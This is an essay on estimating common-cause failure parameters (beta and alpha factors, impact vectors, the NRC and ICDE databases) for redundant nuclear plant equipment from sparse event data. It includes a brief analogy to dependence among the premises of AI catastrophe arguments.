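# Estimating common-cause failure parameters from sparse operating-event data, and what the practice suggests for dependent AI risk premises

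## Joint failure of redundant equipment and the quantities to be estimated

Common-cause failure (CCF) is the failure of two or more redundant components within a short period because of one shared cause. Engineers study it most closely in nuclear power. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so a plant needs pumps to move cooling water, valves to route it, and diesel generators to supply power if the grid fails. Any of these can fail when needed, so plants install more of them than the job requires, perhaps two or four pumps where one would do. This redundancy helps only to the extent that the spares still work when the first pump fails.

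A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), also called a probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), is a model that combines the probabilities of component failures and other events into the probability of an accident. Much of it consists of fault trees, diagrams that begin with an unwanted outcome, such as the loss of all cooling water, and work down through AND and OR gates to events whose probabilities someone can estimate, such as one pump failing to start. According to *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* (Bäckström, He and colleagues, 2026), such a model supports the case for an operating licence and helps plant staff judge a maintenance plan or an unexpected fault.

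### Why the single probabilities do not multiply

If two pumps each fail to start on one demand in a hundred and their failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1E-4 (one in 10,000). In general, the probability that two events both occur equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Multiplying the pumps' individual failure probabilities is therefore correct only if the second pump is no more likely to fail when the first fails than at other times.

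Now suppose that a technician sometimes puts the wrong lubricant in both pumps, and that this makes both seize on one demand in 5,000 (2E-4). Wrong lubricant then accounts for only 2% of each pump's failures, and someone reading the records of either pump alone could easily miss it. But it is the main cause of joint failure, because it is twice as likely as both pumps failing by coincidence.

The lubricant example is invented, but *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Schroeder and Smith, 2018) lists real events of this kind from the American database of common-cause failures. In 1997, an overhaul with incorrect material affected two of the four service-water pumps in one group. In 2001, four drain valves at another plant all failed to close, and the analysts who coded the event attributed it to design. A coupling factor is a shared feature,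 such as a design, a maintenance crew or a location, that lets one cause affect several components.

Analysts look for shared causes of failure within component groups, which are sets of similar redundant components exposed to the same causes, rather than across every possible combination of equipment in a plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) looks for similarity in mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment when deciding which components belong in a group.

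Analysts model some dependence outside this scheme. If two pumps draw power from one switchboard, the analyst can include the switchboard in the fault tree, where its failure stops both. CCF parameters cover the remaining shared causes, which are too varied or too poorly understood to model individually. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to digital control systems in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*. Because one control failure can stop equipment in several systems at once, they want the model's logic to show that link explicitly.

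In the fault tree, an OR gate replaces the single event "pump A fails". For a group of three pumps, the gate has four inputs: A fails alone, A and B fail from one cause, A and C fail from one cause, and all three fail from one cause. The estimation problem is to assign a probability to each input.

### The beta factor and the alpha factors

Q is the total probability that one component fails on demand, from any cause. The simplest way to split Q uses the beta factor, β, which is the fraction of Q attributed to causes that fail the whole group. The probability that one cause fails every component is then β × Q, and the probability that a given component fails alone is (1 − β) × Q. This single parameter is enough for two components, but it is crude for four because it excludes causes that fail only two of them.

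Alpha factors fill that gap. The alpha factor α_k is the fraction of failure events in a component group that fail exactly k components. If n_k is the number of events in which exactly k components failed, and the group has m components, then

α_k = n_k / Σn_j, with the sum running from j = 1 to m.

The alphas for a group add up to one, and α1, the share of events that fail a single component, is usually close to one. *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish, 2026) reports about 145 events in which a single emergency diesel generator failed to start and one in which both generators of a pair did. So α2 is 1 divided by about 146, or 0.0068.

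American nuclear PRAs mostly use either alpha factors or the Multiple Greek Letter model, which adds further fractions to the beta factor. The first is the fraction of shared-cause failures affecting at least two components that also affect a third, and later fractions continue the pattern for additional components.

The model needs a joint failure probability, but analysts estimate a ratio because the probability is hard to estimate directly. A direct estimate would divide the number of joint failures by the number of occasions on which all the components had to work. The number of occasions is hard to obtain because failure reports contain little information about successful tests. The rarity of joint failures is a bigger problem. At one joint failure in 5,000 demands, a plant that started both pumps every month would wait more than 400 years, on average, to see one. Even data pooled across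 plants contain few joint failures. Ma and colleagues' 2026 paper counts 13 common-cause events of all kinds in the American database for 2017 to 2020. Only two were complete, meaning that one cause certainly failed every component in the group at the same time.

Estimating an alpha factor does not require a count of successful tests, because the numerator and denominator both count failures. The analyst can also estimate Q from the component's own fairly plentiful record of single failures, and use a wider pool of equipment only to estimate the split between single and joint failures.

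This assumes that the split between single and joint failures is the same at the plant as in the pool. Suppose a plant halves Q by buying better bearings but maintains its pumps the same way. With α2 held fixed, the calculated probability of a joint failure also halves, even though the maintenance errors that would fail both pumps are as common as before. The plant's true α2 has risen, but its own record is too short to show the increase.

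### Two pumps, then four

Suppose each pump has Q = 0.01 as before and the plant tests its pumps in turn, which engineers call staggered testing. The probability that a common cause fails the whole group is then Q multiplied by the last alpha factor. The averages for American plants are α2 = 0.0205 for a group of two and α4 = 0.0025 for a group of four, based on the pooled events of 1997 to 2015 analysed in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021).

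For two pumps, the common-cause term is 0.0205 × 0.01 = 2.05E-4, and the term for two independent failures is about 1E-4. Either kind of failure causes the same loss of cooling, so the analyst adds the terms and gets about 3E-4, three times the estimate from independent failures alone. The second pump is still well worth its cost, since a single pump would fail about thirty times as often as the pair.

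If four pumps fail independently, the probability that all four fail is 0.01⁴ = 1E-8, or one in a hundred million. The common-cause term is 0.0025 × 0.01 = 2.5E-5, or one in 40,000, which is 2,500 times larger. Mixed failures, such as one cause failing three pumps while the fourth fails on its own, add far less. Going from two pumps to four would cut the risk ten-thousandfold if failures were independent, but on these figures it cuts the risk about twelvefold.

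The example also shows that the beta factor can overstate joint failure in a larger group. Applying β = 0.0205 from the pair to all four pumps gives 2.05E-4 again, as if the two extra pumps added no protection against shared causes. The alpha-factor figure is eight times lower because some causes that reach two pumps do not reach four.

According to Bäckström and colleagues, giving full credit for redundancy hides real risks and leaves a plant's managers with little reason to improve anything, while giving no credit makes it impossible to tell which safety investments are worth the money. Giving partial credit depends heavily on numbers like 0.0025, which also affect regulation. When inspectors find a lapse at a plant and the NRC calculates how much risk it added, the raised potential for common-cause failure often accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

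### How the plant tests its pumps

The pump calculation holds only for staggered testing. Under simultaneous testing, the same alpha factor gives a different joint probability because the two kinds of test can reveal different things.

In a staggered scheme the plant tests one pump at a time. If the pump passes, nothing more happens until the other pump's turn. If it fails, the crew tests the other pump straight away. (Some plants skip this follow-up on less important equipment, and then a joint failure can enter the records as two separate faults.) Let Q1 be the probability that a given pump fails alone and Q2 the probability that one cause fails both, so that Q = Q1 + Q2. Each test of a single pump can uncover its own failure or the joint one. The fraction of failure events that turn out to be double is therefore Q2 / (Q1 + Q2), which is Q2 / Q, and so

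Q2 = α2 × Q (staggered testing).

In a simultaneous scheme every test runs both pumps. It has two ways to find a single failure, one for each pump, and still only one way to find a double failure. The fraction of double events is now Q2 / (2Q1 + Q2). Solving for Q2 gives

Q2 = [2α2 / (α1 + 2α2)] × Q (simultaneous testing).

The second formula can be illustrated with 1,000 failure events. If α2 = 0.0205, 979.5 of them are single failures and 20.5 are double failures. The double failures account for 41 of the 1,020.5 failed pumps, or about 4%. The shared cause therefore accounts for about 4% of each pump's failure probability, and the common-cause term in the example rises from 2.05E-4 to about 4.0E-4. For two pumps, this share is the beta factor, which equals α2 under staggered testing and roughly twice α2 under simultaneous testing.

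An analyst who picks the wrong formula is thus off by a factor of about two for a pair, and by more for larger groups. This error would be easy to avoid if event reports recorded how the plant had been testing, but they generally don't. Degonish can assume staggered testing for diesel generators because the plants' operating rules require a check on the remaining generator within 24 hours when one is out of action. For many other components the testing scheme is unknown, and the pooled events behind α2 = 0.0205 come from a mixture of schemes. Degonish compares this to Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about the length of a random chord of a circle, which has no single answer until someone specifies how to draw the chord. The estimate of 2.05E-4 for two pumps could be off by the same factor of two.

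### The symmetry assumption

Alpha factors depend on how many components failed, not which ones. To calculate the probability that two particular pumps fail together, the analyst has to assume symmetry, meaning that every pair in a group is equally likely to fail together, as is every set of three. In a group of four, each pump belongs to three pairs, so under staggered testing the formula gives each pair a probability of one third of α2 × Q.

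One event in the list that Ma and colleagues published in 2018 shows how the symmetric formula can go wrong. In a group of four pumps that remove heat from a shut-down reactor, a blown fuse in 1999 affected both pumps on one side of the system. Two pumps that depend on the same fuse are more likely to fail together than two pumps on opposite sides. In the extreme case, where every double failure in the group is of this sort, each same-side pair would fail together with probability α2 × Q, three times what the symmetric formula gives, and opposite-side pairs would never fail together. If the plant needs a working pump on each side, the formula would then understate the danger from double failures by a factor of three. If it needs both pumps on either one side, double failures would pose no danger, but the formula would still give a positive probability that they disable the system.

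A second kind of asymmetry arises when the components themselves differ, such as when one pump is older or runs more often, so there is no single Q to multiply. Bäckström and colleagues suggest the Basic Parametric Model, in which the analyst enters the joint probabilities directly and each component keeps its own total failure probability. In principle, the model also allows one pump to belong to several groups, which would suit the case of the fuse, but the software they describe does not yet support this. The analyst also needs an estimate of each joint probability, which is hard to get because joint failures are scarce. That scarcity was the reason for working with ratios.

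An argument that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe usually depends on several premises that must all be true. Multiplying their individual probabilities assumes that they are independent, just as an engineer does when calculating the chance that two redundant components both fail as 0.01 × 0.01. But one underlying fact could make several of the premises true together, and because no such catastrophe has happened, there is no record of joint outcomes to show how often they coincide.

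## How failure reports become a database of common-cause events

The nuclear industry's record of joint failures comes from reports that plants write for other reasons, either to satisfy a regulation or to track equipment performance. A typical report describes one breakdown at one plant. Analysts at Idaho National Laboratory (INL), working for the NRC, read these reports and decide which breakdowns belong together as a common-cause event. The results go into the NRC's CCF database, which INL maintains and which supplied the American averages for α2 and α4 in the pump example.

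### From the plant to the database

INL uses two kinds of reports. Federal regulation requires plants to send the NRC a licensee event report after certain events, and the public can search these reports back to 1980. The rule covers a single cause that disables two independent trains of a safety system (a train is one full set of the equipment that does a job). It generally does not cover the failure of one pump while the redundant pump still works. A database built only from licensee event reports would therefore include many joint failures but omit most single ones, making the alpha factors much too high.

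Most of the single failures come from the equipment records that every American plant sends to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the plants' operators set up. The reporting system has changed its name several times since 1980, and the NRC calls the current one the Industry Reporting and Information System. It covered more than a million devices in 2014, according to *NRC Reactor Operating Experience Data* (St. Germain, 2014). INL receives INPO's data every quarter and processes the failure records for selected equipment.

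INL's engineers code the records, which means translating each written account into fixed fields such as the component, the way it failed and the cause. They do this themselves because plants don't write their records for risk assessment, and two plants may describe the same fault differently. One engineer enters each record and a second checks it independently. Twice a year the software picks a random sample for further review.

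INL files all the documents about one plant on one day together, which helps avoid double-counting a breakdown that appears in both streams. But if two pumps fail for the same reason three weeks apart, their records are filed under separate dates, and an analyst has to notice the connection. INL also searches for common-cause events one reactor at a time, so the search isn't set up to find a single cause that disables a diesel generator at each of two neighbouring reactors. Ma and colleagues reported in 2026 that INL plans a limited study that will search whole sites for such events, covering diesel generators, service-water pumps, and the screens and strainers that keep debris out of the water.

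### Four criteria and two events

An event enters the database as a common-cause failure if it meets four criteria, which St. Germain sets out roughly as follows:

1. At least two components fail, degrade, or have a defect that would have made them fail if the plant had called on them.
2. The failures fall close enough together in time that the equipment might not have done its job.
3. A single shared cause and coupling mechanism accounts for them.
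4. The failures lie within the established boundary of the component.

The first criterion includes equipment that never failed in service. For example, two idle pumps can count if an inspector finds the same crack in both. This gives analysts more events, but they then have to judge how likely the cracked pumps were to fail.

The fourth depends on where analysts set a component's boundary. A diesel generator's boundary would normally include its own starting relays but not a shared switchboard. Without a fixed boundary, the same fault could appear in the model twice or not at all.

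The failure of four drain valves to close in 2001 clearly meets all four criteria. It is coded as "complete" in the list of events that Ma and colleagues published in 2018, which means it meets the first three. It meets the fourth because the valves themselves failed.

A 1998 event from the same list is much less clear. Two diesel generators, the only ones in their group, failed to start because of faulty relays. The analysts recorded their doubt in fractions, scoring the event as 1.8 single failures and 0.1 of a double failure. That adds up to 1.8 + 2 × 0.1 = 2 failed generators, so they evidently had no doubt that both had failed. Their doubt must concern the second or third criterion. Perhaps the generators failed some time apart, or the relays went bad for unrelated reasons. The score amounts to a one-in-ten chance that this was a true joint failure and a nine-in-ten chance that it was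 two separate ones.

Such a decision can greatly change the estimate for one type of equipment. Degonish's diesel data contained about 145 single failures and one double failure. If analysts had recoded that double failure as two coincidental single failures, the observed α2 would have been zero. Recording a second double failure would have roughly doubled the observed α2.

### Causes and coupling factors

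The third criterion requires both a cause and a coupling mechanism because a cause alone doesn't explain why more than one component failed. In the invented example of the wrong lubricant, the proximate cause of each pump's failure is the seized bearing that the repair crew finds. The root cause is the underlying fault that the plant would have to correct to prevent a repeat, perhaps a mislabelled drum in the store. The coupling factor is that one technician serviced both pumps from the same drum. If different people had serviced the pumps from different drums, the same mistake would probably have stopped only one of them.

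The proximate cause is usually clear from the event report. Finding the root cause takes an investigation, which a plant may not carry out for a cheap part that it can replace.

The NRC's 1998 guidelines on modelling common-cause failure divide coupling factors into hardware, operation and environment. The 2001 drain valves probably illustrate hardware coupling, since the analysts blamed the design and the four valves presumably shared it. Loose connections found in 1998 on both battery chargers in a group are an example of operational coupling. The analysts attributed them to human error, and the most likely link is a shared maintenance crew or procedure. Environmental coupling is easiest to see at a plant's water intake. In 2003, high wind drove debris into one plant's intake and disabled three of six strainers, and two years later grass disabled three of six at the same plant. The debris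 would have reached the strainers even if each had come from a different manufacturer.

The database also assigns each event to one of five groups of causes.

| Cause group | What it covers | Example from the database |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Internal faults, wear, drifting settings | Faulty relays in two diesel generators, 1998 |
| Design | Errors in design, manufacture, construction or installation | Two of eight breakers failed to trip when the turbine tripped, 2000 |
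| Environment | Heat, vibration, debris, extreme conditions | Wind-driven debris at a water intake, 2003 |
| Human | Errors in operation or maintenance, poor procedures | Loose connections on two battery chargers, 1998 |
| Other | The state of another component, or an unknown cause | Four core-spray valves opened without a command, 2007 |

The groups overlap more than the table suggests. In 1997, a plant overhauled two service-water pumps with the wrong material. The analysts coded the cause as design, a group that includes installing an incorrect part or material, but someone else could reasonably call it a maintenance error and put it under human causes. The Electric Power Research Institute (2026), which electricity companies fund, considers it a limitation that each event gets only one cause code. The choice of code affects any estimate for a particular kind of cause, but not an ordinary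 alpha factor.

Common-cause events go through more review than other records. Two INL analysts check that each event qualifies and is coded correctly. A PRA analyst then compares the results with experience from risk models, and experts from outside INL do a final review. These experts usually come from an industry body such as the Pressurized Water Reactor Owners Group. They know the equipment well, but the plants they represent benefit when fewer events count as common-cause, because that lowers their calculated risk. Ma and colleagues concede that identifying and coding these events still takes engineering judgement despite these checks, since analysts can interpret the same event differently or make different assumptions about what the equipment had to do.

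### Why the single failures have to be counted

An alpha factor is a share of all failure events, so INL has to count independent failures as well. The 1997–2015 data that Ma and colleagues used to update their generic distributions contain 268 common-cause events (212 partial and 56 complete) and 7,492.8 effective independent failures. The independent count isn't a whole number because analysts score some ambiguous failures as fractions. Common-cause events make up about 3.5% of the total, and complete ones 0.7%.

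If plants had failed to report one in five of their independent failures, the recorded count of these failures would fall to about 5,994 and the common-cause share would rise from 3.5% to 4.3%, even though common-cause events were no more frequent. Missing one of the 268 common-cause events changes the estimated share by nearly 0.4% of its value, about thirty times the effect of missing one independent failure. INL is therefore right to put effort into reviewing the common-cause events, but a steady bias in reporting independent failures could still distort the estimate as much as a handful of wrongly coded common-cause events.

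The counts of joint failures and single failures also have to cover the same equipment over the same period. If analysts treat the starting relay as part of the diesel generator when they look for joint failures, they must also count single-generator failures caused by the relay.

### The shrinking supply of events

Joint failures have become much rarer in the American data. Ma and colleagues give these totals in their 2026 paper:

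| Period | All CCF events | Per year | Complete events | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 32.8 | 25 | 5.0 |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21.2 | 23 | 4.6 |
| 2007–2011 | 78 | 15.6 | 14 | 2.8 |
| 2012–2016 | 44 | 8.8 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 2017–2020 | 13 | 3.3 | 2 | 0.5 |

These totals reach 348 by the end of 2011, well above the 268 events for 1997–2015, so the two counts must come from different selections of the database.

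The annual number fell by a factor of ten, while the number of operating American reactors fell by only about a tenth, so closures explain little of the decline. Plants may have removed many shared causes, and the European data discussed below give some support for this. Plants could also have changed what they report, or analysts what they accept as a common cause, and we can't separate these explanations using the totals alone.

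The decline is good for safety but makes estimation harder. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* uses the latest 15 years of data so that its estimates reflect recent industry performance. Each update therefore drops the oldest years, which have the most events. If events were spread evenly within each period in the table, the window from 2006 to 2020 contains about 156 events. If 2021 to 2025 continued at 3.3 a year, the window from 2011 to 2025 would contain about 89. Complete events would drop from about 26 to an expected 12, and chance alone would typically move that count up or down by three or four. Those 12 events would have to cover pumps, valves, generators and all other component types.

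Keeping the older events would enlarge the sample, but many of them happened under conditions that plants have since changed. INL has already moved the starting year twice, from 1985 to 1991 and then to 1997, each time to exclude earlier years with many more events. The choice of starting year changes the estimates. Ma and colleagues expect the shortage of events to get worse and think meaningful estimates may need a new method.

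They also say that the next update, using data from 2011 to 2025, was due in 2026, but it does not appear to have come out by early December. The available estimates therefore still rest on data from 2006 to 2020. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives a general set of estimates. INL has since used the same data to produce two more sets, one that separates failures by cause and one that separates them by type of equipment, such as pumps, valves, generators and strainers. Ma and colleagues favour using the equipment set instead of the general one until the next update.

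### Pooling across countries

Another way to get more events is to combine the records of several countries, which is the purpose of the International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE). *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, by Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, explains that joint failures are so rare that no country can learn enough about them from its own plants. Members agree on common coding guidelines because events would be hard to combine if each country coded them differently.

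The Nordic C-book is one set of estimates for analysts based on the ICDE data. A group of Nordic risk analysts first published it in 2016, and a second edition with twice as much data followed in 2021. *Update of the Common Cause Failure Reliability Data Book* (Håkansson and Johanson, 2022) describes how the compilers combined Swedish, Finnish and German events for pumps, diesel generators, valves and other components. Those three countries had too little data on batteries, so the compilers used data from all the ICDE members.

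The C-book mainly reports rates of joint failure per unit of time rather than alpha factors. Its compilers therefore need to know how long each component group was under observation, which is easier to establish than how many times the group was required to operate. An analyst can convert the rates into alpha factors using a separate estimate of how often single components fail.

Pooling assumes that an event at one plant could have happened at the others. The compilers split the data to make this more plausible, for example by separating pumps that run regularly from pumps on standby, but each split leaves fewer events in each group. The first edition divided pumps differently, by whether they handled clean or raw water, so its pump results cannot be compared with those of the second.

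The pooled estimates remain very uncertain. For a pair of diesel generators failing to start together, the 95th percentile of the C-book's rate is about five times the mean and more than 700,000 times the 5th percentile, which is close to zero. Doubling the data also changed some estimates. The rates for check valves, which let water flow in only one direction, fell by 50–70%, while the rate at which all four motor-operated valves in a group fail to open rose by 25%.

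Håkansson and Johanson also sorted the events from 1990 to 2019 by cause. Design-related events declined markedly, while those that arose from human actions or procedures before an accident stayed almost constant. A plausible reason is that a plant can correct a design flaw permanently, whereas each round of maintenance creates new chances for error. If so, human causes will make up a growing share of the shared causes that remain, and a data pool full of old design faults will be a poor guide to them. The pattern depends on analysts distinguishing design errors from human errors consistently over thirty years, which can be hard, as the 1997 pump overhaul shows.

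### Who can check the data

Outsiders can check only part of this work, because they can read the licensee event reports but not INPO's equipment records, which are proprietary. INL may publish industry averages from those records but not failure reports that identify a plant's equipment. St. Germain wrote in 2014 that only INPO members and NRC staff could request access to the CCF database. The ICDE Project is stricter. It describes confidentiality as a condition of its operation and opens its database only to working-group members who have contributed data, although it publishes summary reports on individual types of component. The methods have sometimes been hard to obtain too. The original version of Ma and colleagues' 2021 report on prior distributions went only to the NRC, and INL later revised it for the public.

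Confidentiality probably makes plants more willing to report failures candidly, but it also prevents independent researchers from recoding the events behind an alpha factor, even though they can repeat the arithmetic. They could look up a joint failure in the public reports and disagree with its score, but they would have no comparable way to check the thousands of single failures in the denominator.

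## Impact vectors: scoring uncertain events with fractions

Some event reports make it easy to count how many components failed together. Others describe one pump that failed and another that ran hot, or two pumps that failed a month apart, and the analyst has to decide how far to treat them as a joint failure. The analyst records this decision in an impact vector, which lists the expected number of occurrences in which 1, 2, 3 and so on components failed in that event.

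The 1997 overhaul with incorrect material is a simple case. Two of the four service-water pumps failed, so the vector is [0, 1, 0, 0], meaning one double failure and no single, triple or quadruple failures. After converting events from groups of other sizes, analysts add up the vectors for all events to get the counts n_k in the alpha-factor formula.

### The three judgements

The NRC's 2007 coding guide, NUREG/CR-6268 Revision 1, builds the vector from three judgements, which match the first three criteria for a common-cause event. The analyst gives each component a degradation value, which is roughly the probability that it would have failed to do its job. The analyst then gives the whole event a timing factor, which reflects how close together the failures came, and a shared-cause factor, which reflects how likely one cause is to explain them all. The guide offers only a few values for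 each judgement.

| Value | Degradation of one component | Timing of the failures | Evidence for a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Failed completely | Effectively simultaneous | Strong |
| 0.5 | Badly degraded | Somewhat separated | Moderate |
| 0.1 | Slightly degraded, or a fault just beginning | Widely separated | Weak |

An unaffected component gets 0. The guide also allows a degradation value of 0.01 for a component that the plant reported as inoperable even though the fault barely affected it.

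The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published rules for some of these judgements in *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992). If a diesel generator has two starter motors and one breaks, the generator can still start, so the analyst should not count a failure. A fault that appears once and vanishes when the crew repeats the test is, at best estimate, not a failure. Neither is a fault that only the test conditions could have caused, if those conditions were harsher than a real emergency. A fraction is needed when a pump is degraded but still running, because under the rules the analyst must then judge whether it might have failed within its mission time, the period for which it must work in the PRA.

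For standby equipment, the IAEA scores timing by comparing the gap between failures with the plant's opportunities to discover a fault. Suppose pump A fails, a test reveals this a week later, the crew repairs it, and pump B then fails. The pumps were never out of action together, even if the same bad lubricant ruined both. Had no test come between the failures, both pumps would have been out of action at the same time without anyone knowing. A three-week gap between failures can therefore receive a high timing factor at a plant that tests quarterly and a low one at a plant that tests weekly.

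Whether failures share a cause is harder to judge because a failure often requires two things to go wrong. The IAEA distinguishes a conditioning event, which makes a component vulnerable, from a trigger event, which makes it fail. In its example, a maintenance crew fails to seal a pump's control cabinet, and a steam leak later fills the room with moisture. A second pump fails from the same cause only if its cabinet was also unsealed and the steam reached it too. Maintenance errors also differ in how likely they are to affect more than one pump. An error in the written procedure misleads every crew that follows it, but one technician's slip is unlikely to disable two pumps unless the technician works on both within a short time. If an event report gives the cause only as "maintenance error", an analyst can't tell which kind occurred.

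### From three factors to a vector

Let d₁, d₂ and so on be the degradation values, and let w be the timing factor multiplied by the shared-cause factor. The guide treats w as the probability that the event was a true common-cause event. With probability 1 − w, it was a set of unrelated failures. For a group of two, the formulas reduce to

F₂ = w × d₁ × d₂

F₁ = w × [d₁(1 − d₂) + d₂(1 − d₁)] + (1 − w) × (d₁ + d₂),

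where F₁ and F₂ are the two entries of the vector. The first part of F₁ covers a shared cause that ends up failing only one of the components. The second part counts each component's failure separately, on the reading that the failures had nothing to do with each other. In larger groups, F_k is w times the probability that exactly k components fail, and the unrelated failures again go into F₁.

For the 1997 overhaul, the degradation values are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and w is 1. Exactly two pumps fail with certainty, so the impact vector is [0, 1, 0, 0].

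The two diesel generators with faulty relays have the vector [1.8, 0.1]. Setting d₁ = d₂ = 1 and w = 0.1 gives F₂ = 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 and F₁ = 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, as recorded.

Ma and colleagues list the event involving two battery chargers with loose connections as [1.45, 0.025]. One charger failed completely and the other was badly degraded, so d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 0.5. With w = 0.05, F₂ = 0.05 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.025. The single-failure entry is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 1.5 = 0.025 + 1.425 = 1.45. Both results match the listed values.

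The factors for the relays and the chargers are reconstructions, since Ma and colleagues list only the finished vectors, but the guide's scale allows few alternatives. Under these formulas, F₁ + 2F₂ always equals d₁ + d₂. For the chargers that sum is 1.5, and the only two values on the scale that add up to 1.5 are 1 and 0.5. So w must be 0.05, which the permitted factors can produce only as 0.5 × 0.1. The vector doesn't determine which factor was which. The analysts may have had moderate evidence for a shared cause and faults that came to light far apart, or weak evidence and faults that came to light fairly close together. For the relays, one factor was 1 and the other 0.1.

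The formulas also multiply degradation values as if damaged components failed independently, which is awkward in a method for measuring dependence. Suppose an inspector finds the same crack in two idle pumps, and the analyst gives each a degradation value of 0.5 and sets w to 1. The formulas produce [0.5, 0.25]. But if the cracks are identical, an emergency would probably break both pumps or neither, so the vector should be close to [0, 0.5], which doubles the probability that both fail.

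The gap widens quickly in larger groups. If four pumps each have a fault that is just beginning, scored at 0.1, the formulas give a probability of 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, that all four fail. If the four faults would develop at the same rate, the probability is one in ten. Real pumps differ in load and in the depth of their cracks, so the true probability lies between these figures, but the formulas are least reliable when every component is slightly damaged.

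### Averaging different readings of one report

An analyst who distrusts the formulas for the cracked pumps can weigh the possible readings directly. The two readings are that both pumps would have failed, [0, 1], and that neither would have, [0, 0]. Weighting them equally gives an average of [0, 0.5].

The same approach works for any ambiguous report. Suppose moisture has stopped two of three pumps and the third pump's cabinet is damp. The analyst gives a weight of 0.9 to the possibility that the third pump would have kept going, [0, 1, 0], and 0.1 to the possibility that it would have failed, [0, 0, 1]. The weighted average is [0, 0.9, 0.1]. The guide's formulas are a standard way to do this averaging, and the relay score is 0.9 × [2, 0] + 0.1 × [0, 1].

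A tenth of a joint failure cannot actually occur, though. Adding an event like the relay failure to Degonish's diesel data, which contain about 145 single failures and one double failure, shows how entering such a fraction affects an estimate.

| Treatment of the added event | Single failures | Double failures | α2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated failures, [2, 0] | 147 | 1 | 0.0068 |
| Averaged score, [1.8, 0.1] | 146.8 | 1.1 | 0.0074 |
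| One joint failure, [0, 1] | 145 | 2 | 0.0136 |

If the weights are right, 0.0074 is a sensible best estimate of α2. But if someone discovered what had really happened to the generators, the observed fraction would be either 0.0068 or twice that. The average doesn't show this range, and an analyst who later receives only the total of 1.1 double failures cannot tell how much of it rests on a doubtful event.

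With many doubtful events, some of this uncertainty cancels out. Ten events scored like the relay failure add up to [18, 1], or one expected joint failure. If the ten are independent and the scores are accurate, there is a 35% chance that none of them was a true joint failure, a 39% chance that exactly one was, and a 26% chance that two or more were. With a hundred such events, the true total would usually fall between about 4 and 16, a much narrower range relative to the expected total of 10. Few types of equipment have records that long. A larger pool also doesn't help if the scores share a bias. If events that analysts score at 0.1 are truly joint failures three times in ten, the total is too low by a factor of three however many events there are.

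However, most of the judgement may lie in deciding which events to score as a full 1. Of Ma and colleagues' twelve example events, ten have whole-number vectors. The relay and charger events together add only 0.125 of a joint failure, and counting both as certain would add less than two to the ten already counted. The total for this list therefore depends mainly on the decisions to score events as a full 1, and the resulting vectors don't show any doubt the analyst had about them.

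### Whether analysts agree

Small differences of opinion have large effects on a scale this coarse. Suppose a second analyst reads the report on the battery chargers and agrees with the database team on everything except one factor, which the analyst scores as 0.5 instead of 0.1. Then w rises from 0.05 to 0.25, the vector changes from [1.45, 0.025] to [1.25, 0.125], and the event's joint-failure count is five times higher. If two analysts differ by one step on both factors, with one choosing 0.1 for each and the other 0.5, their joint-failure entries differ by a factor of 25.

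In the 1980s the European Community's Joint Research Centre ran the Common Cause Failure Reliability Benchmark Exercise, which bears on how much analysts differ in practice. *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987) describes how the organisers gave ten teams the same problems on a real system, the auxiliary feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in Germany. Each team had to identify, model and quantify the dependent failures, and the organisers then compared the results. It was one of four such exercises, which Poucet's *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (1991) presents as an attempt to measure the uncertainty in risk assessment itself. The others dealt with system reliability, human error and accident sequences.

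The IAEA concludes from the European exercise, and from a Scandinavian one of the same period, that the choice of common-cause model matters little if the analysts use a consistent set of data. A team using alpha factors and a team using another standard model will get similar answers from the same event counts. When their answers differ, the difference comes largely from the data, including how each team interprets the event reports.

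Scoring is only one part of that, because teams can also select different events or transfer them differently to the system they are analyzing. *Benchmark exercise of the European Community on common cause failure* (1986), one contractor's account of its work, warns of two types of error in this transfer that produce extremely pessimistic results when analysts apply data to a system with a different number of redundant components. The IAEA's lesson therefore supports putting effort into data rather than new models, but it doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from the fractions in the impact vectors.

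Criteria and interpretations also differed between countries. Johanson, Rasmuson and colleagues (2004), in *General Insights from the International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, call these differences a serious obstacle to one country's use of another's data. The ICDE Project began in 1994 and has coding guidelines, but a report on how to interpret and quantify the data is still in preparation, according to the OECD NEA's project page, *International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*.

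Defenders of written scales can reply that without them, an analyst who announces that an event counts as 0.025 of a joint failure gives a reviewer nothing to check. Separate scores for degradation, timing and shared cause could show the reviewer that the two coders agree about the chargers' condition and differ only over timing, which the plant's test records might settle. Written rules also remove some disagreements, such as whether a broken starting motor counts when the generator has a spare.

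Some limited evidence suggests that written rules make analysts more consistent. In *Study of common cause failures. Phase I*, Los Alamos Technical Associates proposed sorting equipment outages into six classes, including independent failures, failures that cascade from one component to another, and outages caused by the loss of something the component needs, such as power. Seven participants tried the scheme on event data, with results the study describes as "very encouraging". This supports the claim that people can learn to sort events reproducibly. But the scheme was evaluated in the same study that proposed it, the number of participants was small, and classifying an event is easier than deciding whether the evidence for a shared cause deserves 0.5 or 0.1.

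Even if analysts agreed perfectly, their scores could still be inaccurate. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days can count how many were wet. An analyst who scores a hundred events at 0.1 usually has no such check, because the plant repairs the failed equipment and nothing that happens afterwards shows whether the original failures had one cause. Better root-cause investigations would settle some of these events, and coders could then compare their earlier scores with the findings. Until someone does that on a large scale, the 0.1 in the relay event's vector is a convention among trained analysts, and its accuracy as a probability is unknown.

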